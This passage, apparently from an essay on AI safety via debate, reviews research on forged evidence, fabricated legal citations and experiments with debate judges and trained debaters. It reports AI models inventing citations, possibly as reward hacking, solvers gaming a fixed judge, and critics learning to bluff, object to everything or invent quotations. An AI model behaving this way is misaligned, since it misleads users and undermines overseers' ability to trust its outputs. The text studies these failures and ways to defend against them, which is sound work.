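Chen and colleagues also allow the oracle to be an external database such as the web. Their robust tasks, which tolerate a few wrong answers, offer some protection. A task that looks up 10,000 records and tolerates errors in 1% of them would survive 100 forged records. This helps against a forger who must forge each record by hand, but much less against one who can produce thousands.

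### Quotations that nobody can make up

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) built a debate in which fabricated quotations were easy to identify. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. A program compared each debater's quotations with the story and marked exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

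This tool marks every invented quotation as "unverified", no matter how easily a debater can produce them. The judge still has to heed the mark, though, and Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions.

The researchers also tried the debate without quotations, and judges became less accurate because debaters with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote, without making arguments. More persuasive debaters tended to use more and longer verified quotations.

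An exact quotation can still mislead a judge who doesn't know its context, for instance if the character speaking is lying. A bigger limitation of Khan and colleagues' experiment is that nobody could forge the story itself. Both debaters had the same copy, and the right answer was whichever one fitted the text. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could make up a different story and the judge couldn't find out. They expect useful debates to rely on trusted sources or data, such as experimental results in physics.

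In a debate about published research, the same tool would verify quotations from forged and genuine papers alike.

### A hundred forged papers

Planted papers can change the result in the example from Li and colleagues, where the judge believes a claim if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose the claim is false and 33 of the 99 genuine papers support it. Alice would lose if she defended it honestly. But if a forger adds 100 supporting papers, 133 of the 199 papers now support the claim, or just over two-thirds.

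The forgeries also let Alice pass the test for arguments that depend too heavily on single items. With 199 papers, a majority is 100, so her conclusion would fail only if she were wrong about at least 34 of her 133. Her argument's sensitivity is therefore 133/34, or about 3.9, which is within the limit of 4. If the judge checks only whether the paper Bob picks at random supports the claim, the check can't expose her, because all 133 do.

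The protocol can still work if the judge recognises forgeries, because each paper has to be correct as well as supportive. About three-quarters of Alice's papers are forged, so a paper picked at random will probably be a forgery. The table assumes the judge never rejects a genuine paper.

| Forgeries that the judge recognises | Chance that one pick exposes Alice | Chance that at least one of ten picks does |
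|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 8% | 54% |
| 40% | 30% | 97% |
| 90% | 68% | Over 99% |

Even a judge who recognises only 40% of forgeries would therefore do well against forgery on this scale. However, she also has to avoid mistaking genuine papers for forgeries. If she rejects one in 20 genuine papers, an honest debater who relies only on genuine papers would lose 40% of debates with ten picks.

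Counting papers works as a safeguard only if the papers are separate pieces of evidence. Producing a hundred misleading papers used to take many mistaken or dishonest researchers, but now one person with a language model could write them. The judge could count laboratories instead. Suppose the 99 genuine papers come from 33 laboratories with three papers each, and 11 of those laboratories support the claim. If all the forgeries name the same fictional laboratory, 12 of 34 laboratories, or 35%, appear to support the claim. But if the forger invents 33 laboratories, 44 of 66 appear to support it, which is two-thirds again. The judge therefore has to establish who is behind each source before she can count the independent ones.

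### False citations in court

Courts already receive many filings that cite sources that don't exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. Many came from lawyers, or from people representing themselves, who had drafted a document with AI and not checked it.

Better models have not reliably solved the problem. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early versions referred to a nonexistent case or gave a case the wrong name. The rate fell to 1.2% in mid-2024 but was 6.6% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones that are harder to check.

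The researchers then tested whether AI could find such errors. They altered citations in excerpts from genuine legal briefs, added some AI-written summaries of cases, and gave models tools for searching legal databases and the web. GPT-5 found the largest share of errors:

| Error | What a checker needs | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A complete archive | Over 80% |
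| The name and the reference belong to different cases | A complete archive | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | A copy with the official page numbers | 53% |
| The quotation has a word or two changed | The text of the case | 95% |
| The case does not support the claim | The text, and some legal judgment | 83% |

GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an error the researchers had labelled. For Claude Code with Opus 4.8, that figure was 76%, but the system found only 63% of the labelled errors.

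Checking also took much more work than fabricating. GPT-5 needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt, although half the excerpts had no more than two citations. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had over 1,000 citations. If the person who files a document doesn't check it, the opposing lawyers, the clerks and the judge have to.

Courts have responded with heavier penalties, and one judge wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". But a penalty deters people who know they may be submitting something false. Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers often don't know that AI can invent cases, and that they lack access to the databases that would show a case is fake.

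### Models that invent sources on request

Asking a model to support its answer can lead it to invent sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some had completed only basic training on text, while others had also gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. A third of the questions had no correct source, so any citation would be wrong.

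When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for at least two citations, the share of answers with an invented citation rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to 45%. Models without post-training rarely cited anything. Asking them for citations reduced their fabrication rate from 9% to under 1%, but a model Naboulsi added later got worse, so the pattern may not be general.

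Naboulsi also trained a simple evaluator on surface features, such as the number and format of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It ranked a post-trained model's answer above that of a counterpart without post-training in 86% of pairs, mainly because the post-trained model included more citations.

These results fit the idea that models learn to invent sources because training rewards answers that look well supported. Naboulsi doesn't consider this proven, since the models may have just been following the instruction to cite something. To settle the question, an experiment would have to change the reward during training. The models were also much smaller than today's leading systems.

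A debate judge impressed by the number of sources would reward the same behaviour as Naboulsi's evaluator. But in a debate, the opponent gains by looking up the sources and reporting any that don't exist.

Such a search may be inconclusive. Naboulsi found that automatic database searches agreed with hand-assigned labels on only 46% of a sample. The searches could not distinguish a nonexistent source from one the databases did not cover, or establish whether a real source supported the claim.

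### Checking the source and checking the world

Finding a paper in a database is only the first of several checks that the judge may need.

| Question about a paper | How to check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Find it in an archive | Someone may have forged it before it entered the archive |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | Compare the quotation with the text | The context may change their meaning |
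| Does it support the claim? | Read it | The authors may have invented the data |
| Are the data genuine? | Examine the original records or repeat the measurement | The authors may have made an honest mistake |

AI can help with the first three checks, because they involve searching and reading. It can also look for signs that the data were made up, but a careful forgery may not contain any. In that case, the judge needs evidence from outside the document.

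#### Digital signatures

Laboratory instruments could sign their results. The instrument computes a signature from each file and a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes a single digit in the file, the signature no longer matches. Skill at writing convincing reports doesn't help a forger produce a new signature without the secret key. Signatures could expose later changes to files such as the DNA scans in the first section, if the instrument signed the original and the key has stayed secret.

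However, a valid signature shows only which key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. If a technician fills the sample bottle with tap water, the instrument will measure the tap water accurately and sign the result. A forger can also invent a laboratory, create a key for it and sign fabricated files, so the judge needs a trustworthy list of which keys belong to real laboratories. Much genuine evidence has no signature, including almost everything from before such a system existed.

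#### Trusted archives

The judge could instead accept only sources from an archive that screens what it admits. The more complete the archive is, the more likely it is that a missing source is fabricated. Suppose a court receives 1,000 citations, of which 100 are fabricated. If the archive holds 99% of real cases, 9 genuine citations will be missing, so a missing citation has a 92% chance of being fabricated. If it holds only 80% of real cases, 180 genuine citations will be missing, and the chance falls to 36%.

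Liu and colleagues contrast how easily citations can be checked in Canada and the United States. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of cases since 2001, and a Canadian tribunal remarked that checking a citation there takes only "a simple search." Free American archives have gaps, and commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per search.

An archive that rejects most forgeries can still fill up with them if forgers can submit as many as they like. Suppose an archive holds 90 genuine papers, 30 of which support a false claim, and its reviewers miss 5% of forgeries. If a forger submits 100 papers supporting the claim, five get in, and 35 of the archive's 95 papers support it. If he submits 1,800, 90 get in, and 120 of 180 papers support it. If the reviewers missed only 1% of forgeries, he could get the same result by submitting 9,000. The archive would do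 better to confirm each author's identity and limit how many papers it takes from each one.

The judge also gains little by repeating the archive's own checks, because every forgery in the archive has already passed them.

#### New measurements

The judge could also have a measurement repeated, which is like uncovering the coin. This is expensive, but debate can reduce how many measurements she needs to repeat. If repeating a study would expose 90% of invented results, repeating one of Alice's 133 papers at random would expose Alice about 68% of the time, and repeating two would expose her about 90% of the time. Someone the judge trusts has to do the work, since a debater who controls the sampling could swap the bottles. Measurements of events that happened only once can't be repeated, so for those the judge has to rely on records.

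### What courts have decided so far

Courts have long had rules for authenticating records. Under US federal Rule 901, a party that presents a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it genuine. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, includes a draft of a stricter rule, 901(c), for suspected AI forgeries. It has two steps:

1. The party that challenges an item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated at least part of it.
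2. The party that presented the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic.

The draft's explanatory note says the higher standard is justified because anyone can now make a deepfake easily and cheaply. It also says that testimony from a witness who knows the people or events would ordinarily no longer be enough for the second step, because a forgery could fool the witness too.

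The committee decided in May 2026 to keep the draft in reserve because few courts had faced the problem. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that a party openly presents as AI output without an expert to explain it. The committee revised the proposal after public comments but did not advance it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put it more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule was necessary. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing"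 the project. In Canada, Ontario was moving ahead with draft civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) expected the text that month.

The survey may understate the problem, because judges can report only the forgeries that someone noticed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. Prosecutors later had the charges dismissed without a public explanation, and nobody disclosed the fabrication in open court until the informant's own sentencing for obstructing justice. Brinsa found no sign in the public record that a forensic examination had exposed it.

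The draft rule might not have helped the defendant, because it covers only fabrication by generative AI and nobody has established that AI produced the recordings. A defendant in that position may also know that an event never happened but have no evidence of how someone faked the recording.

An AI debater may be better able to meet the first requirement because it can search a document for contradictions. If it finds none, it faces the same difficulty.

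### Dismissing genuine evidence as fake

The draft rule requires the challenger to present evidence because a party could otherwise force its opponent to authenticate every recording just by calling it a deepfake. The note to the rule also discusses the "liar's dividend", the danger that jurors who know about deepfakes will stop trusting any evidence.

Courts can already stop some attempts to exploit this. In one case the note cites, a court refused to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. In another, a court overturned a verdict after a lawyer told the jury, without basis, that the other side's videos were "manufactured".

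Automatic checks can also discredit genuine evidence. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in a free American archive failed to find. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 66% of them fabricated, apparently because it treated the failed lookup as proof. GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere and flagged 25%. In a debate, such mistakes would hurt an honest debater who relies on obscure sources.

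How much a judge should trust a forgery detector depends on how common forgeries are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items.

| Items the judge receives | Flagged items that are genuine | Unflagged items that are forged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 genuine, 10 forged | 50 of 59 (85%) | 1 of 951 (0.1%) |
| 1,000 genuine, 1,000 forged | 50 of 950 (5%) | 100 of 1,050 (10%) |

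If a judge rejects every flagged item when forgeries are rare, most of what she rejects will be genuine. When forgeries are common, the flags are much more reliable, but one in ten of the items that pass is a forgery. She therefore needs to estimate how common forgeries are, for example by thoroughly checking a random sample.

A debater can help the judge by naming a particular paper and giving her a reason to doubt it that she can check, but it helps her little to hear that papers are easy to forge.

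## How judges decide in experiments, before and after debaters are trained to win

A debater can point out a specific flaw, but the judge still has to use that information well. Researchers have tested judges by running debates on questions with known answers and counting the correct verdicts. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed.

### When only the debaters have read the story

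Many early experiments used reading comprehension tasks. Khan and colleagues, for example, used stories that the judge could not read. In the version described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the stories are 5,000 to 8,000 words long and the judge chooses between two answers. A judge who guessed would be right half the time, and so would one who always believed a consultant, because a consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time.

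In the first experiments, debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Later debates helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues found clearer gains in 2024, with human judges in their experiment right up to 88% of the time.

The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and multimodal problems, including some where the judge was a weaker model that could see the whole problem. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had little or no advantage in that setting.

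A likely reason is that the debaters in the reading experiments could quote from a story the judge couldn't read. Suppose the question is where a character hid a key. If one debater quotes the sentence in which she puts it under the clock, the judge learns the answer, but he could have found that sentence himself if he had the story. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so part of the original gain probably came from the debaters finding evidence rather than from the judge weighing arguments better.

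Supervisors of AI will face both situations. A supervisor who can't read a million lines of code needs debaters to find the relevant line, while one who has a short proof but can't follow it needs help with the reasoning. The 2024 results were less encouraging about the second kind of help.

### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested the harder situation with five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model wrote a solution and the weaker one judged whether it was correct. In the debates, a critic based on the stronger model first said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

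The researchers scored the judges on macro-F1, which averages one score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything does badly on this measure even if most solutions are correct. The researchers also had the judges' written reasoning reviewed to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself.

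| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 7 to 14 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 16 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | None | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | None | 67%, 53% |

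The gain for the first pair depended on the judge's instructions. In the three pairs where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. This reduction matters for training because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to give more of them.

In those three pairs, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution. In the other two, it was no better, so it could give the judge little help. The judges in those two pairs also did less of their own work when they had a critique, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it.

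The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both present in three pairs and both missing in two, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. A later account that adds a mathematics task, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), describes the split as a threshold in the judge's capability, above which debate helps.

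Rebuttals had almost no effect on verdicts. In the three successful pairs, 94–99% of verdicts were the same whether the judge read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's first statement. In the theory, extra rounds help because each one narrows the dispute to a smaller claim, but the rules of these debates didn't require debaters to do that.

### Why it matters whether the judge checks

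When the critic is honest, a judge who accepts its objections without checking them can score at least as well as one who checks. Suppose an honest critic assesses 85 of 100 solutions correctly. A judge who repeats the critic's opinion is also right 85 times, while a judge who checks each objection herself, and makes some mistakes, might be right 80 times.

Now suppose training rewards the critic whenever the judge rejects a solution, so the critic learns to object to all 100. The judge who trusts the critic rejects every solution and is right only 40 times. The other judge can still be right about 80 times if she can tell real flaws from invented ones.

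The critics in the five pairs had no such training. They were free to agree with a solution, and their mistakes were mostly approving bad solutions rather than making up objections to good ones. The experiment shows that a judge can use an honest critic, but debate requires more than that.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have a view on a question before they judge it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges could question them over three rounds. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

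| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

The difference between debate and consultancy was large for mainstream judges, but for sceptical judges it could have been due to chance.

In 140 of the consultancy sessions, the judge started with the right answer and an unopposed AI argued for the wrong one. By the end, only 49% of those judges were still right. Having an opponent helped somewhat, as mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies.

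Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debate, about as often as people, and 78.5% when the researchers gave it a human participant's background and beliefs and told the debaters about them. Every kind of AI judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The researchers also tested a set of climate claims, but only with AI judges.

### People gained more than AI judges

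A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), found a sharper difference between people and models. It used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general account, along with specific claims that fitted one or the other. On supersonic aircraft, for example, the false account was that none had ever existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a specific claim, each keeping to its assigned account. About half of the judges began by believing the false account.

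Before a debate, 38 of 92 human judges (41.3%) were right, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) were. Among the 80 who heard a consultant instead, the number who were right fell from 41 (51%) to 39 (49%). The study's title is based on this contrast, but the debate group started lower, below 50%, and so had more room to improve. Debate leads by nine points in the final scores, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small.

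The AI judges' results varied from model to model:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models were also accurate on these topics before the debate. A judge who starts out right 85% of the time can improve by at most 15 percentage points, but a clever case for the wrong side can reduce accuracy by much more. The table therefore doesn't show that people are better judges of arguments.

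Carro and colleagues tried to balance the judges' starting beliefs by instructing models to believe either the true or the false account. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50% to 60% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 52% to 51%. Debate strengthened whichever belief Claude started with, making it slightly more accurate when it began with the true account and less accurate when it began with the false one.

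The good results for AI judges on COVID-19 claims don't necessarily conflict with this, because they compare debate with consultancy. A judge can do better with two debaters than with one consultant and still do no better than it would alone. The COVID-19 debaters also had relevant sources to cite.

Combining the verdicts of several human judges improved accuracy. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by confidence, groups went from 46% correct before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before voting brought no further improvement. Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49% to 44% correct when they had to reach a consensus, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. Panels of seven that mixed several models improved from 58% to 64%.

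### Sincerity and presentation

Checking whether a model argues worse for something it doesn't believe tests part of the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. The researchers had first asked each model the same questions repeatedly and in different words, and kept only those that every model answered consistently.

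All four models won more often when they defended their own view. However, about 85% of the time, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question regardless of which debater argued for it. If the debaters and the judge tended to share opinions, the debaters may have won more often because the judge already favoured their view. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether this advantage helps correct answers win, and a model might argue just as persuasively for a false view it believes.

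Two other results suggest that judges respond to factors other than the merits of the arguments. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more often in nearly every pairing. When GPT-5 compared single arguments outside a debate, it rated those that went against the debater's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant, although they had won less often in the debates.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then changed the presentation of one side's speeches, rewriting them in one of four ways designed to exploit known weaknesses in human judgement. In some debates they rewrote the speeches making the true accusation, and in others those making the false one. Each of 369 people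 read a single debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If people would otherwise have split evenly, about 59% would have sided with the debater who had this help. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

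The rewrites mostly changed style, though one method also added a supporting reason. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an ordinary debater would probably gain less. A trained debater might gain as much or more, since training also selects for whatever sways the judge.

A more important limit is that the opponent never got to respond. The researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed out padded or misleading passages. The experiment measures how far unchallenged presentation moves people, and 8.6 points may overstate the effect when the opponent can object.

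### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Training gives a debater thousands of chances to learn what persuades a particular judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that training debaters made the judge more accurate, after an earlier attempt had failed to show a significant gain. It used the hidden-story design, so it did not test whether training would help a judge who could see everything.

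*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* took up that question with mathematics problems similar to those in a national school competition. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which did not change during training. The training worked as follows:

1. One copy of the model, Alice, writes a solution.
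2. Another copy, Bob, writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

The researchers compared this with training in which the judge saw only Alice's solution. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without Bob, training led to reward hacking. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all her solutions influenced the judge by means unrelated to mathematics. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob, the judge continued to reason through the solutions step by step, and its verdicts stayed about as accurate as before for much longer.

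| What determined Alice's reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore gained 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, the 45% of the performance gap that the paper reports. The gain in peak accuracy is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so won't know when to stop training.

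Bob learned to recognise wrong answers reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for classifying solutions correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The theory of debate accounts for the effort of finding a flaw and pointing to it. In practice, persuading the judge may take further effort, because a judge whose verdicts are noisy or hard to change can fail to accept a true objection.

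### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem, whether he was right or wrong, because the judge favoured long critiques. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that, with current models, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

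A word limit stops Bob from gaining an advantage through quantity, which takes almost no effort when a machine does the writing. It doesn't make a false objection any harder to write, and it may leave him too little room for a true one. A hundred words is plenty to show that someone added two numbers wrongly, but perhaps not to explain a subtle mistake in a long proof.

The restraint also worked less well when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its responses to under 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply to him raised her accuracy to nearly what it had been with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply had made no difference.

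### Critics that learned to object to everything

Another team that trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time got less reassuring results. The solver became more accurate, as in the Google DeepMind experiment, but the critic learned to win with harsh, empty objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because the solver learns from the differences in reward between its attempts. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still get a higher reward on average, so training still favours them. But if 60% of the solutions are correct, the judge assesses only about 45% of all solutions correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin.

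Whether this counts as failure depends on how developers use debate. If they only want a better solver and discard the critic after training, the solver's accuracy matters most. If they also want the critic to warn users about wrong answers, a critic that objects to every answer is useless.

The two experiments differed in several ways, and a third differed from both:

| | Google DeepMind | The other mathematics experiment | Guan and Hou |
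|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the debater | The estimator, with larger models for the final claims |
| Task | Problems the model often got wrong | Easier problems | Questions about long passages |
| Accuracy of answers | Rose and held | Rose | No reliable improvement |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed reliable for longer | Got worse | Uninformative or exploited |

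*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the other team's result partly to its task. The debaters could already solve most of the problems, so the other team had to cap the length of their reasoning to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real flaws to find and can raise its score only by getting the judge to reject good work. The other team's critics could also write several hundred words, well over the limit in the Google DeepMind experiment.

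The judge probably mattered too. When the Google DeepMind researchers weakened their judge but kept the same models and problems, their critic also began bluffing. Nobody has varied the task, the judge and the word limit one at a time across both set-ups, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on the prover-estimator protocol to test whether training can produce the kind of estimator that the theory proves exists.

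Their debaters began as two copies of a model with about a billion parameters and argued about passages that were often several thousand words long. Larger models judged whether the last, simplest claims were true, and the researchers used those judgments to train the estimator's probabilities and reward the prover. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, and they updated the prover only every fifth round.

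The debaters did not learn to argue truthfully. They either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information, much like the pooling equilibria of signalling theory. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what debaters can learn from this kind of training, and argue that the models' small size does not fully explain it.

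That may be true, but models this small are a poor test of it. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to write a valid probability. The protocol's guarantees assume that both sides play nearly as well as they can, and a model that can't follow the rules falls far short of that. The experiment does show that the right incentives aren't enough to make debaters learn the right behaviour.

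### Whether the critic needs training at all

If trained critics tend to bluff, developers might do better with untrained ones. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, investigated this without training any models. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Picking the solution a judge scores highest from a sample of about ten gives a rough idea of what training would favour.

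On programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone yielded solutions that were more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critique before the judge scored them fixed this. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no significant difference. Replies from the solver helped on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

The Google DeepMind researchers reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than training with the judge alone. Both results could be right, because a solver has time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks during a long training run, but can't learn it from a choice among ten or twenty solutions. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions in its main experiments, too few to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

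### What the debaters were free to make up

How much any of this says about cheap fabrication depends on whether the debaters could fabricate anything.

| Experiment | Limits on false statements |
|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Debaters could make false claims, but the judge saw which quotations were genuine |
| Rahman and colleagues | Both sides received relevant sources to cite |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Nobody had to defend an answer it thought was wrong |
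| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | One side had to keep to a false account of the topic |
| Liu and colleagues | The instructions forbade invented facts and outside evidence |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | The usual instructions told the critic not to mislead, but it earned more by winning |

The detective stories show that people can be swayed without any invented facts, but they don't show how much more invented facts would sway them. The 2026 comparison of people and models comes closer to testing fabrication, because one debater had to present a false picture of the world. People's judgments still improved, though they were wrong in over 40% of cases afterwards. None of these experiments let a debater plant a forged document where the judge would look for confirmation.

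The Google DeepMind experiment is the best evidence on whether instructions can prevent fabrication. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, while others were told to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, both behaved the same way. With the weakened judge, the critic, Bob, regularly invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem. The judge could have checked Bob's claims against the problem and Alice's solution, since it had both, but it usually accepted them. A program like the one Khan and colleagues used could have marked the false quotations automatically.
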